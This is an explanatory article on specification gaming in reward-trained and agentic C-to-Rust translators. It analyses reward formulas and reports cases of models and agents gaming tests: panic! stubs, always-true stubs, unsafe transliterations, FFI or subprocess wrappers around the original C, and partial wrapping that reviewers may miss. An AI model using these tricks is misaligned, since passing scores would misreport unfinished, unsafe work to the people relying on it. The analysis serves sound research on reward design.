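# Specification gaming in reward-driven C-to-Rust translation

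## What translating C to Rust is for, and how a translation is scored

C-to-Rust translation converts existing C programs into Rust. Most operating systems and much embedded and network software are written in C, and Rust is a newer language for the same kinds of work. The main purpose of translation is security, because C lets a program misuse memory in ways that attackers exploit, and the Rust compiler rejects most code that could do so. Rewriting a large C program by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers build automatic translators, most of which now use large language models.

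An automatic translator is usually scored by how often its Rust behaves like the original C on a set of tests. In reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely, the score is the reward. When a model works as an agent and revises its code over many attempts, the score determines which attempt is kept. Specification gaming means scoring well on a measure while defeating its purpose, whether or not this is intentional. For example, a translation might pass every test but keep every memory bug in the original.

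### Memory safety and undefined behaviour in C

A program is memory-safe when it reads and writes only memory that belongs to the data in question, and only while that data exists. C leaves this to the programmer. The small library below stores a growing list of integers:

```c
#include <stdlib.h>
typedef struct { int *data; size_t len, cap; } Buf;

Buf *buf_new(void) { return calloc(1, sizeof(Buf)); }

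void buf_push(Buf *b, int v) {
    if (b->len == b->cap) {
        b->cap = b->cap ? 2 * b->cap : 4;
        b->data = realloc(b->data, b->cap * sizeof(int));
    }
    b->data[b->len++] = v;
}

int buf_get(const Buf *b, size_t i) { return b->data[i]; }
```

`buf_new` creates an empty buffer, and `buf_push` appends a number, asking for a larger array when the old one is full. `buf_get` returns the element at index `i` without checking that there is one. (For brevity the code never frees its memory and ignores failed allocations.)

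Suppose a caller pushes 10, 20 and 30, and the array now has room for four numbers. Index 2 gives 30, index 3 gives whatever bits are in the unfilled slot, and index 4 reads past the end of the array. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (CMU SEI) lists out-of-range subscripts among C's undefined behaviours. Svoboda's *Educational Undefined Behavior White Paper* quotes the C standard's definition of undefined behaviour as behaviour on which the standard "imposes no requirements". The program may print a stray number, crash, or expose a password stored nearby to an attacker, and the standard allows all of these outcomes. The standard deliberately doesn't require range checks, because checking each access takes time and the program would have to keep track of the size of every array.

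`buf_push` can also cause a use-after-free. When `realloc` enlarges the array, it may move the array and free the old memory. A caller who saved the address of the first element then holds a pointer to freed memory, and the C compiler need not report the use of that pointer.

Memory-safety bugs cause a large share of the security vulnerabilities in older software. Hong and Ryu (2025), in *Automatically Translating C to Rust*, attribute about 70% of the vulnerabilities in Microsoft's code to them and cite the Heartbleed bug in the encryption library OpenSSL as a well-known example. In *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA describes memory-safe languages as the most comprehensive mitigation available.

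### What safe Rust guarantees, and what `unsafe` permits

A Rust programmer asked for the same library might write this:

```rust
pub struct Buf { data: Vec<i32> }

impl Buf {
    pub fn new() -> Self { Buf { data: Vec::new() } }
    pub fn push(&mut self, v: i32) { self.data.push(v); }
    pub fn get(&self, i: usize) -> Option<i32> { self.data.get(i).copied() }
}
```

`Vec` is the standard library's growable array, so the programmer no longer has to write the arithmetic on lengths and capacities or decide which code frees the memory. The Rust Project's *What Is Ownership?* states that every value has exactly one owner at a time, and that the program frees the value when its owner goes out of scope. Assigning a `Vec` to another variable moves the ownership, and the compiler then rejects any use of the old variable, so two owners can never free the same memory.

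Code that does not own a value can borrow it through a reference. The Rust Project's *Aliasing* gives the rule that a value can have any number of read-only borrows or a single mutable one, but never both at once. The compiler's borrow checker enforces this rule and checks how long each reference may live. It catches the hazard in `buf_push`. An example program in the Rust Project's *Storing Lists of Values with Vectors* takes a reference to the first element of a vector, pushes another element and then prints through the reference. The program does not compile, because the push may have moved the array in memory.

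An index is usually known only when the program runs, so Rust checks it then. Indexing a five-element vector with `v[100]` causes a panic, which by default prints an error message and ends the program, or at least the thread that panicked. The `get` method instead returns an `Option`, which is `None` when the index is out of bounds, and the caller has to handle that case before using the number. In the translation above, index 2 gives `Some(30)` and index 4 gives `None`.

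These guarantees do not ensure that a program is correct. The Rust Project's *What Unsafe Rust Can Do* lists leaking memory, deadlocking, overflowing an integer and aborting as safe. A `get` that returned `None` for every index would be memory-safe but useless, which is one reason a translation needs tests.

Some work cannot be done within these rules, and for that Rust has the keyword `unsafe`. It permits five further operations:

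- following a raw pointer, which is Rust's equivalent of a C pointer
- calling an unsafe function
- changing or reading a mutable global variable
- implementing an unsafe trait (an interface whose promises the compiler cannot check)
- reading a field of a union, where several fields share the same storage

The borrow checker still checks references inside an unsafe block, but the programmer becomes responsible for using the five operations correctly. According to the Rust Project's *Behavior considered undefined*, the programmer must ensure that safe code calling the unsafe code can never trigger undefined behaviour. Unsafe code that meets this standard is sound. Undefined behaviour anywhere affects the whole program, including code outside the unsafe block.

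Calls between the two languages also need `unsafe`. Rust and C call each other through a foreign-function interface (FFI), and both sides must follow the same application binary interface (ABI). The Rust Project's *FFI* defines an ABI as the conventions for how data and computation cross a language boundary. The C ABI specifies, for example, how a function receives its arguments and how a structure is laid out in memory. Rust's compiler cannot inspect the C function and treats its declaration as an unchecked import. Even a call to C's `abs`, which returns the absolute value of an integer, normally needs an unsafe block.

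### The stated purpose

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, runs the largest coordinated effort in the field, TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust). The programme's premise is that bug-finding tools are not enough and that the language itself should reject unsafe programs. It aims to translate C into Rust with "the same quality and style that a skilled Rust developer would produce", and to eliminate the whole class of memory-safety vulnerabilities in C programs.

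Style matters partly for safety, because the compiler can guarantee safety only for code written in the safe part of Rust. Hong and Ryu show this with C2Rust, a widely used translator that works by syntactic rules. It turns each C pointer into a raw pointer, so a misplaced `free` goes unnoticed in the Rust just as it did in the C. A safer translation needs information that C source leaves implicit. Writing a Rust signature requires deciding whether a pointer's holder should free the memory or only look at it, and whether a function uses a pointer parameter for input or output.

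MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the translators in the programme. In *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026) say they assess functional correctness, safety, performance and idiomaticity (how far the code follows Rust's conventions), in roughly that order of importance. They also observe that translating a C program into entirely unsafe Rust to get past the borrow checker makes it no safer.

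*Humanity is stained by the sins of C*, a blog post by a programming-languages researcher, argues that "correct translation" has no settled meaning. In C, the counter of a `for` loop is an ordinary variable with an address, and the loop body can pass that address to another function, which can change the counter. Rust's `for i in 0..10` doesn't allow this. The two loops are interchangeable only if the body never changes the counter, and most bodies don't. C code therefore specifies more behavior than its author intended, and a translator that preserved all of it would produce unsafe Rust. The `Vec` translation, for example, drops the original's memory layout and its readable but unfilled slots, which probably nobody needs. The post adds that Rust has no complete formal semantics against which to prove such a choice correct. That objection is fair, but it applies more to proofs than to practice,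 where developers rely on tests.

### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test runs the C program and its Rust translation on the same input and compares what they do. This is useful because most software has no written record of the correct output for each input, but running the C program produces one. The developer needs only inputs, not a reference translation or a human judge. A training run or an agent can use the fraction of tests passed directly as a score.

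For the buffer library, such a test might push 10, 20 and 30 and then read indexes 0 and 2. The C version returns 10 and 30, and the `Vec` version returns `Some(10)` and `Some(30)`. A few lines of adapter code unwrap the `Some` values and compare the numbers, which are equal.

The TRACTOR benchmark works the same way on a larger scale. Each test records command-line arguments, standard input and environment variables, along with the output, error text and return code that the program should produce. For a library, a harness (the code that runs the tests) loads the compiled file, calls a function by name through the C ABI and compares the resulting state with the expected one. Okhravi and colleagues call this an empirical notion of correctness, limited by test coverage, and say they do not prove equivalence. *Automatically Translating C to Rust* describes other systems that reuse the original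 project's end-to-end tests, generate random inputs with a fuzzer, or test one function at a time. As is typical, *SpeC2Rust* (2026) judges semantic equivalence primarily by whether the translated project passes the original end-to-end tests, which all eight of its projects did.

The distance between this score and the purpose can be put exactly. Write C(x) and R(x) for what the C and the Rust do on input x, and let T be the finite set of test inputs. The score is

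```
score(R) = (number of x in T with R(x) = C(x)) / (number of x in T)
```

A Rust translation R of a C program C should satisfy R(x) = C(x) on every input x where C has defined behaviour, have no undefined behaviour on any input, and be code that a Rust programmer would be content to maintain. The score checks the first requirement on only a sample of inputs. It barely tests for undefined behaviour and doesn't measure how the code is written.

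The buffer's tests use only valid indexes because the C defines no correct result for `buf_get` at index 4, so a test there would have nothing to compare the Rust with. The same is true of the other inputs on which the C is dangerous, so leaving them out need not be a sign of carelessness. Okhravi and colleagues take the compiled program as their reference even in these cases ("C means what LLVM does", LLVM being the compiler toolchain they use), but their automated scoring currently skips any test that they know to exercise undefined behaviour.

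Checking only a sample of inputs also lets faulty translations through. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, took the eleven systems that had released both the original C and their Rust in runnable form, generated new inputs, and counted a difference only where the C had no undefined behaviour. All eleven had released faulty translations, with 160 separate defects in total. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations, and for 81 of those the released check had never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the fault. For C2SaferRust, which rewrites standard Unix utilities, the re-test ran 8,574 cases, compared with 47 in the system's own check. Syzygy's translation of a compression program had passed a million random inputs of at least ten characters each, but it writes nothing when the input is empty,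 whereas the C writes a final block.

The count of 160 is probably low, since Hassnain's own test programs caught between 20% and 91% of deliberately planted bugs, depending on the system. When a system's check ran an input that exposed a bug and compared the outputs in full, it generally caught the bug. The checks fall short mostly because of which inputs they use, and this matters more when the tests also guide the translator. Hassnain's wider survey includes 25 systems that revise their Rust after running it on inputs, and only six of them report results on inputs not used for revision.

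### Why a translation turns out badly

A bad translation can have more than one source, and the remedies differ.

The reward may permit it. Consider a version of the lookup that keeps C's pointers, with a `Buf` laid out as in the original:

```rust
pub unsafe fn buf_get(b: *const Buf, i: usize) -> i32 { *(*b).data.add(i) }
```

The raw-pointer version passes the same tests as the `Vec` version and reads past the end of the array at index 4, exactly as the C does. A score built only from equivalence tests cannot distinguish the two, so if the raw-pointer version is easier to produce, training or repeated revision may well settle on it. This is an inference from how the score is built, but similar behavior has been observed directly with other measures. Okhravi and colleagues have seen translations switch off whole categories of style warnings across a project, which lowers the warning count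 without fixing the code. The remedy in such cases is to change what the score measures.

The test harness may also require unsafe code. A test program that calls `buf_get` by name through the C ABI cannot use a method that returns `Option<i32>`. It needs an exported function that accepts a raw pointer, and dereferencing that pointer requires `unsafe`. TRACTOR's library tests, but not its tests of whole executables, impose this requirement so that the Rust library can replace the C one in place, which lets a project migrate piece by piece. Unsafe code at this boundary is not gaming, but the requirement explains only a thin layer of it. A translator that writes the entire library with raw pointers goes well beyond what the harness requires.

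Finally, the translator may lack the skill to translate the code correctly. Older models often made errors that the compiler caught. When Hong and Ryu translated GNU packages with GPT-4o mini, 44% of the functions did not compile, and code that does not compile earns no reward. Tests can miss subtler errors. When His2Trans translated a C library of string buffers, it produced an append function that ignores its length argument, so appending one byte of "hello" appends all five. Hassnain found that none of the 14 tests His2Trans ran for that library called the function, and that the original project's own test for it fails on the Rust version. About half the defects in translations by ACTOR (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) concern reading numbers, often because the translation uses Rust's standard `parse` method, which is idiomatic but rejects some text that C's `scanf` accepts, such as " 12" with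 its leading space.

These sources can combine in a single function, and it is not always possible to tell from the finished code which were involved. One of the programs that Hassnain re-tested, a poker calculator translated by a system called SACTOR, contains a stub that returns true for every card. SACTOR's test printed the failure but exited with the code for success, and the acceptance check read only the exit code. The model may have been unable to translate the function, or the stub may have survived because the check did not penalize it. Whether the stub counts as specification gaming does not depend on which explanation is right, but the remedy does. A stronger model might have written the function properly, while a check that read the printed result would have rejected the stub in either case.

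## The reward functions used to train and steer translators

Rewards for code translation are mostly based on whether the output compiles and how many tests it passes. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing the main reward on running the code wherever tests can check equivalence, and using correctness to guide any reward term for a secondary goal such as efficiency. Two C-to-Rust systems from 2026, TRAVEL and DepTrans, train language models with rewards of this kind. As of December 2026, they appear to be the only published C-to-Rust translators that use reinforcement learning.

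### TRAVEL: test results and a score for the reasoning

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, train models of 3 to 7 billion parameters to translate C one function at a time. Most C-to-Rust datasets lack tests that can run, so a larger model writes five inputs for each function, and the original C supplies the expected outputs. The model in training writes out its reasoning and then the Rust. The execution term of its reward is

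```
r_exec(R) = -1               if R does not compile
            -1               if R passes no test
            passed / total   otherwise
```

With five inputs, the reward can only be −1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and the step from no correct answers to one is by far the largest. If a Boolean C function returns true on three of the five inputs, a Rust stub that always returns `true` would earn 0.6. This example is derived from the formula, not observed in the trained model, but the poker calculator's stub described earlier has the same form.

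The other term is a learned score for the reasoning. Before reinforcement learning starts, TRAVEL runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a chain of reasoning one step at a time and spends more attempts on branches that have worked well. The prompts include a library of Rust rules: use `Box` or `Vec` instead of `malloc`, return an `Option` where the C returns a null pointer, and prefer references to raw pointers. A finished translation scores +1 if it passes all its tests and −1 otherwise, and the search gives each step the average score of the translations that follow from it. A reward model then learns to predict this average from the C, the reasoning and the Rust. The final reward is half the execution term and half this prediction.

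The training target for the "reasoning reward" comes from the same five tests, so the reward is not an independent judgment of quality. A chain of reasoning that reliably led to working raw-pointer code would get a high value. The Rust rules influence which examples the search produces, and the model imitates those examples in a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, but the rules are not part of the reward.

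The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly translated 71.1% of 515 programs from xCodeEval, a public benchmark, after the full training and 68.3% after the supervised stage alone. Removing either reward term reduced the number of correct translations by four or five, too small a difference to say much about what each term contributes.

Luo and colleagues also report a fall in the unsafe rate, which is the fraction of translated functions that contain unsafe code. It fell by about 13 percentage points on each of two benchmarks of systems code, one with 100 functions from Huawei and one with 107 from the Linux kernel. Neither reward term counts unsafe code directly, so this would be a surprising effect of reinforcement learning. The figure, however, compares TRAVEL with the average of six alternatives, five of which only prompt a model without training it. The remaining alternative is supervised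 training without reinforcement learning, and the comparison with that one looks different:

| Unsafe rate | Huawei, supervised only | Huawei, TRAVEL | Linux, supervised only | Linux, TRAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion | 11.0% | 5.0% | 9.3% | 10.3% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 10.0% | 19.0% | 27.1% | 24.3% |
| CodeGemma, 7 billion | 7.0% | 3.0% | 4.7% | 8.4% |

The average over the six pairs is 11.5% before reinforcement learning and 11.7% after it, so the fall seems to come from imitating examples that the search found under the Rust rules. Reinforcement learning raised some individual results and lowered others. These functions have no tests, and at most 54% of TRAVEL's translations of them compiled, so a low unsafe rate does not mean that the translations work.

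### How GRPO turns rewards into training

TRAVEL and DepTrans both use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each C function the model writes a group of translations, and the algorithm scores each one relative to the rest of its group. The relative score is called the advantage:

```
A_k = (r_k - mean(r)) / std(r)
```

Here `r_k` is the reward of translation k, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Training makes translations with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing a translation's probability, and a penalty discourages the model from moving far from its supervised version.

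The following example applies this to TRAVEL's execution term alone. It assumes that the function has ten test inputs, because five cannot produce a pass rate of 0.9, and that the original C is available to link against. The model writes four translations, though TRAVEL uses groups of eight. Two are wrappers that call the original C through the FFI, one is a line-by-line transliteration, and one is safe Rust with a small error that fails one test. In a variant of this group, a program that does not compile replaces one wrapper.

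| Translation | Reward | Advantage | Reward in the variant | Advantage in the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFI wrapper | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +0.62 |
| FFI wrapper, or the program that does not compile | 1 | +0.58 | −1 | −1.73 |
| Transliteration | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +0.62 |
| Safe Rust with one error | 0.9 | −1.73 | 0.9 | +0.50 |

In the original group the mean reward is 0.975 and the standard deviation only 0.043. The safe translation lies 0.075 below the mean, which is 1.73 standard deviations. The failed compilation in the variant pulls the mean down to 0.475 and widens the standard deviation to 0.85, so the same safe translation is now half a standard deviation above the mean. Training discourages the program in one group and encourages it in the other, although nothing about the program has changed. (With TRAVEL's real steps, a safe translation that passes four of five tests gets −1.73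 and +0.42.)

The size of the error hardly matters when everything else in the group ties. If n − 1 translations share one reward and the last falls short by any amount d, the standard deviation is d√(n−1)/n and the amount cancels:

```
advantage of the tied translations = 1/√(n-1)
advantage of the one below them    = -√(n-1)
```

In a group of eight programs, seven wrappers each get an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth program gets −2.65. The eighth program's advantage is the same whether it is a safe translation that fails one test in a thousand or a program that does not compile.

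If the safe translation also passes every test, all the rewards are equal and the execution term does not push the model in any direction. When safe Rust is harder to get exactly right, the reward favors wrappers and transliterations. This inference from the formula assumes that the model sometimes writes them, since training can only reinforce what the model produces. TRAVEL's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote no unsafe code on xCodeEval, either after its supervised stage or after reinforcement learning. An FFI wrapper needs `unsafe`, so the reward probably had little to amplify on those programs.

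Partial credit reduces this effect. If only a perfect score counted, the variant group's rewards would be 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the nearly correct safe translation would get an advantage of −1 instead of +0.50. *CodePivot* (2026) compares four rewards for translation from Python into other languages, including a linear pass rate and an all-or-nothing reward. All four improve on supervised training, and *CodePivot* finds that the linear one best balances making failing programs partly correct with improving partly correct ones further. A drawback of partial credit is that it also rewards the stub that always returns `true`.

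### DepTrans: credit for compiling

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment*, present DepTrans, which translates functions that depend on code in other files. Their reward adds two terms with equal weight:

```
R = 1 / (1 + number of compiler errors) + alignment
```

The alignment term is the test pass rate for functions with tests. For code that cannot run, it is CodeBLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely code resembles a reference version in wording, structure and data flow. The compiler term is graded, so an attempt with one error earns more than an attempt with ten, and the model can learn even when none of its attempts compile. The reinforcement-learning data contain 2,370 single functions and 310 samples from whole repositories.

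In a framework that also repairs its output, the trained 7-billion-parameter model translated 145 test functions; 60.7% of the translations compiled and 43.5% were correct. The base model without this training reached 47.6% and 28.3% in the same framework. Since the training includes a supervised stage, reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the gain.

The compiler term also pays for code that does nothing. In the buffer library, the lookup could become

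```rust
pub fn get(&self, i: usize) -> Option<i32> { panic!() }
```

The Rust compiler accepts this body in a function of any return type, because `panic!` never returns and so never produces a value of the wrong type. The stub contains no unsafe code and cannot misuse memory. It fails every ordinary test of the function. Under DepTrans's reward it compares with a real attempt as follows, using the average CodeBLEU scores that Feng and colleagues report, 0.46 for a model that had learned to write stubs and 0.65 for the model trained on both terms:

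| Output | Function with tests | Function with only a reference |
|---|---|---|
| `panic!` stub | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0.46 = 1.46 |
| Full attempt with one compiler error | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.65 = 1.15 |
| Full translation that compiles and, where there are tests, passes them | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0.65 = 1.65 |

The stub scores lower than a good translation but higher than an attempt that narrowly fails to compile. If each attempt either succeeds completely or has one compiler error, a model would need to succeed a third of the time on functions with tests before attempting a translation earned more reward, on average, than stubbing. On functions with only a reference, it would need to succeed about 60% of the time, because a stub's similarity score is so close to a real translation's. Success rates are most likely to fall below these thresholds on hard functions.

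Feng and colleagues observed this behaviour when they trained a version on the compiler term alone. Of its output, 97.9% compiled and none was correct. They explain that the model learned to exploit the reward with trivial outputs such as `panic!`. This is a documented case of a trained C-to-Rust model gaming its reward, though it comes from a deliberate experiment without the alignment term. The model trained on both terms did not collapse in this way, and it did slightly better than one trained on alignment alone, which got 39.8% right. It may still stub an occasional hard function, and any such stubs would fall, along with ordinary mistakes, in the 17-point gap between what compiles and what is correct.

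TRAVEL's reward removes the incentive to write a stub that panics on every input, because such a stub passes no test and earns −1, the same as code that does not compile.

### Safety and style in the training reward

Neither system explicitly penalizes unsafe code or rewards idiomatic Rust. DepTrans comes closest because, for a minority of samples, it rewards similarity to a reference from a real Rust project, which pulls the output toward that project's style. Its share of lines in unsafe code fell with training, from 1.26% to 0.54% on CRUST-Bench, a set of 100 open-source C projects, and from 2.35% to 1.11% on industrial projects from Huawei. These figures show the combined effect of supervised training and reinforcement learning. An untrained model with 32 billion parameters had even less unsafe code on both sets, so a model can produce little unsafe code without being rewarded for it.

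The newest trained translator uses no reinforcement learning. In *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on Rust code, then on examples of debugging, and finally on paired C and Rust solutions to programming exercises. According to their model card, it successfully translated 87.3% of 200 test programs, up from 72.3% for the base model. A translation counted as successful if it compiled and reproduced every expected output within six attempts. Zhao, Yang and colleagues acknowledge in the card that the default evaluation covers only an initial stage of translation, which may leave raw pointers and unsafe code. Like a test-based reward, the 87.3% figure does not measure whether the Rust code is safe.

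Some reward functions for other languages include a term for safety or structure. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) combines a functional score with a security score based on static analysis. Its small evaluation produced no security findings, so it can't show whether a model would write safer code under the penalty or merely learn to avoid the scanner's patterns. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) trains a model to translate C into GPU code and adds a learned score for the code's structure to the test reward.

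Nobody appears to have published a training run that penalizes a C-to-Rust model for unsafe code. The lack of published cases of models gaming such a penalty is therefore only weak evidence that the penalty would be safe to use.

Experience with graphics code suggests caution about test rewards too. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained to write fast routines for graphics chips. Some of its outputs copied the reference implementation, and others wrapped a broken routine in error handling that fell back to the reference. Both passed as correct until the developers gave zero reward to code containing the constructs these tricks relied on. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, use code analysis and a language-model judge against similar tricks. These tricks closely resemble the FFI wrapper in the GRPO example, but no one appears to have reported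 a C-to-Rust model learning that wrapper through reinforcement learning.

### Retrying against tests without any training

An agent with fixed weights can face the same incentives when it selects revisions by score within one task, instead of being trained on scores across many. It writes a translation, compiles it, runs the tests, and uses the failures to revise the code. It keeps revisions that score better and stops when everything passes. Given the four translations in the GRPO example, this loop would accept either wrapper or the transliteration at once and send the safe version back for repair.

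Compiler errors create a similar incentive. *AdaTrans* (2026) reports that language models frequently use unsafe blocks or raw pointers to suppress borrow-checker errors. In a loop that checks only whether the program compiles and passes its tests, that repair counts as progress. Some systems restrict the options in advance. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, for example, aims to produce Rust without `unsafe`. Li and colleagues, who built ACToR, note in *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (2025) that retry loops are also prone to errors on untested inputs, the kind Hassnain found.

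A retry loop normally affects only the current task, but TRAIL, the system described in *Translator vs. Challenger* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), records lessons from failed and repaired translations and supplies them in later prompts. One lesson is to check the bounds of every index that comes from C pointer arithmetic. A "challenger" agent writes small C programs to expose gaps in a lesson, and a proposed change to the lesson is kept only if the translator then passes the challenge it had failed. During translation, TRAIL accepts a repair only if it succeeds outright or reduces the number of compiler errors or failing tests. Lessons can therefore concern safety, but changes to them and repairs are kept or rejected based on compilation and tests.

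On CRUST-Bench with GPT-5.4-mini, TRAIL passed all tests on 69% of projects, compared with 56% for the same pipeline without the lessons. The fraction of functions without unsafe blocks also rose, from 93.9% to 96.6%, so the lessons did not improve test results by making the code less safe.

The comparison between systems is less reassuring, because the loop that used only compiler feedback had the highest fraction of safe functions with each of the three models Wang and colleagues tried. SmartC2Rust, which also uses test feedback, had a lower fraction, and TRAIL had the lowest of the language-model systems. One would expect this order if pressure to pass tests encourages unsafe code, but the systems differ in many other ways and the gaps are at most four percentage points. The benchmark also supplies idiomatic Rust interfaces for every project, which leaves less room for C-style code.

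The same evaluation includes C2Rust, the rule-based translator. It passed all tests on 98% of the projects, more than any language-model system, so it would rank first if tests were the only criterion. But only 0.13% of its functions were free of unsafe blocks.

Coding agents have produced similar translations without a rule-based tool. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents whole repositories to move to a new language, framework, platform or build system. The agents had no training for the task and never saw the scoring tests, but they could run the original program and compare their work with it. In 30 of 520 runs, the result passed every test, but a code audit found that the migration had not happened.

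One task was to translate cmark, a C library for Markdown text, into Rust. Of 26 attempts, five passed every test, but the audit rejected all five as statement-by-statement transliterations that had moved C's manual memory management into Rust. The audit accepted six other attempts as real migrations, but each failed at least one test. Choosing the attempt with the best test score would therefore have selected a transliteration.

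Hong and colleagues point out that a larger test suite would not fix this. The expected outputs come from the original program, so the original and any copy that preserves its behaviour pass every suite built this way. More tests would catch more errors in the six real migrations, but an exact transliteration would still get a perfect score.

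## Calling the original C instead of translating it

A translator can match a C program more closely than any transliteration does by leaving the program in C and writing Rust that calls it. For the buffer library this takes two short files. The first is a build script, which Rust's build tool runs before it compiles the crate (Rust's unit of packaged code):

```rust
// build.rs
fn main() { cc::Build::new().file("c_src/buf.c").compile("buf"); }
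```

The second is the library itself:

```rust
// src/lib.rs
#[repr(C)] struct CBuf { _opaque: [u8; 0] }

unsafe extern "C" {
    fn buf_new() -> *mut CBuf;
    fn buf_push(b: *mut CBuf, v: i32);
    fn buf_get(b: *const CBuf, i: usize) -> i32;
}

pub struct Buf(*mut CBuf);

impl Buf {
    pub fn new() -> Self { Buf(unsafe { buf_new() }) }
    pub fn push(&mut self, v: i32) { unsafe { buf_push(self.0, v) } }
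    pub fn get(&self, i: usize) -> i32 { unsafe { buf_get(self.0, i) } }
}
```

The build script uses `cc`, a common helper package, to compile the original `buf.c`. The `extern` block declares the three C functions, and each Rust method forwards its call to one of them. Callers get a Rust type with Rust methods, but `get` still runs the original, unchecked C lookup.

### Why more tests do not help

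If the wrapper forwards its arguments correctly, R(x) = C(x) for every input x, because the same C code computes both outputs. The wrapper therefore scores 1 on any test set, as an exact transliteration would.

A wrapper that calls the original C has the greatest advantage in matching its output where the C has undefined behaviour, which a real translation has the most trouble reproducing. In *Agentic C to Rust translation*, Schesch and Ernst trace three failures of their agent ACTOR to undefined behaviour in the C: one program passed `scanf` the wrong type, another gave `atoi` a number out of range, and a third wrote past the end of an array. No Rust program is certain to reproduce what such C does, since the result may depend on the compiler, the libraries, the operating system and the processor. They write that delegating to the original C library through the FFI would avoid this problem,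 "but this compromises safety". If a test requires the original's result on such an input, the wrapper is more likely to pass than a safe translation.

Counting unsafe code doesn't reliably expose the wrapper either. In the file above, 3 of 12 lines of code (25%) contain an unsafe block. But each forwarded function needs only one such line, however long the C behind it is, and the unsafe share counts only Rust code. If a translator turns half of a program into 1,000 lines of safe Rust and leaves the other half, a 1,000-line parser, in C behind a single call, the unsafe share is about 0.1%. Transliterating the parser into 1,000 lines of unsafe Rust instead would raise the share to about 50%, although the parser would be no more dangerous than it was in C.

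### Other ways to keep the C

The crate can link to a precompiled library and contain no C source. It can also depend on a published Rust package that bundles the same C library, in which case the `unsafe` lines are in someone else's code.

For a command-line program, the Rust translation can run the original executable as a separate process, pass it the arguments and input, and return its output. The standard library's `Command` type does this without `unsafe`, so the unsafe share is zero. Intel puts `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of every module its system translates, which makes the compiler reject the `unsafe` keyword there. This prevents direct FFI calls from those modules, but a subprocess call would still compile.

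Partial wrapping is probably the hardest variant to notice. The translator converts the easy functions and leaves the difficult ones in C, so a reviewer who opens a few files at random will mostly find ordinary safe Rust. The functions left in C are likely to be those with the most complicated pointer handling, where memory bugs are also most likely.

### Mixed programs during translation

Many legitimate pipelines also call the original C from Rust, because a partly translated program can't run by itself. If the translator has finished one of a program's 98 functions, an end-to-end test still needs the other 97, and the existing C versions already work. *ENCRUST* (2026) describes SACTOR as testing its translations end to end through the FFI.

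In *SYZYGY*, Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2024) use the original C program as a source of expected outputs. Their system runs the program's tests and records what each inner function receives and returns. A language model then writes code that converts those values into Rust, and the system tests each translated function against them. It adds functions that pass to the Rust codebase and sends the rest back for repair. Rust calls C during the equivalence tests, but the finished program cannot make direct FFI calls because Shetty and colleagues allow no unsafe blocks in it. They translated all 98 functions of the compression library Zopfli this way, turning about 3,000 lines of C into about 4,500 lines of Rust.

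Without a rule like that, C code meant to be temporary can remain in the final output. A pipeline might start with the whole program in C, replace one function at a time, and keep a replacement only if the tests still pass. The tests then pass before any translation has happened and after every accepted step. If the translator fails on a function, the pipeline can keep the C version and still finish with a perfect score, so a run that replaced three functions gets the same score as one that replaced 95. The design produces this result even when the agent isn't trying to cheat.

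C2SaferRust, which uses a language model to improve C2Rust's output, has a similar fallback, but to unsafe Rust instead of C. According to *CRUST-Bench* (Khatry, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), it falls back to unsafe code when it cannot satisfy the constraints. In Schesch and Ernst's comparison, 59% of its output was still unsafe, compared with 70% of C2Rust's. When Intel's system runs out of attempts, it outputs the partial translation up to the function or other symbol it could not translate. This is less convenient for the user, but it makes the gap visible. A pipeline designed to keep the program working could also make the gap visible by reporting which functions are still in C.

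### What agents have been observed to do

No published C-to-Rust study appears to report an agent that presented calls to the original program as a translation, though the opportunity exists. The agent in Schesch and Ernst's ACTOR works in a directory that contains the C source, and its validation step loads the C and Rust libraries side by side. The prompt for libraries specifies byte-identical output and safe Rust "where possible", but has no rule against linking to the C code.

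The agents nevertheless seem to have translated the code. Schesch and Ernst counted 3,931 uses of pointer arithmetic in about 56,000 lines of the agents' Rust, and a wrapper would need hardly any. They also counted 208 external foreign calls, which they describe as calls to the C standard library and between a program's own modules. Some errors also suggest real translation. One version of the signature program SPHINCS+ copied only the first 16 of 32 bytes in places, a bug that is not in the original C.

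CRUST-Bench's prompt forbids FFI calls and unsafe blocks, but its formal criteria for success are that the Rust follows the given interface, compiles and passes the tests. A wrapper that ignored the prompt could meet all of them. Khatry and colleagues found the `unsafe` keyword or an unstable language feature in at most one of the 100 projects for any model they tried, so direct FFI calls must have been very rare. The models dated from early 2025 or before, and most only answered prompts, with no shell in which to compile C.

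*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar task, in which an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write source code that behaves the same way. In early trials without restrictions, agents occasionally submitted a wrapper around the original executable instead. The prompt now forbids this and gives examples, including a script that passes its arguments to the original, a copy installed from a package manager, and a build script that only copies the supplied file. Before scoring, Yang and colleagues also delete every file whose hash matches the original's.

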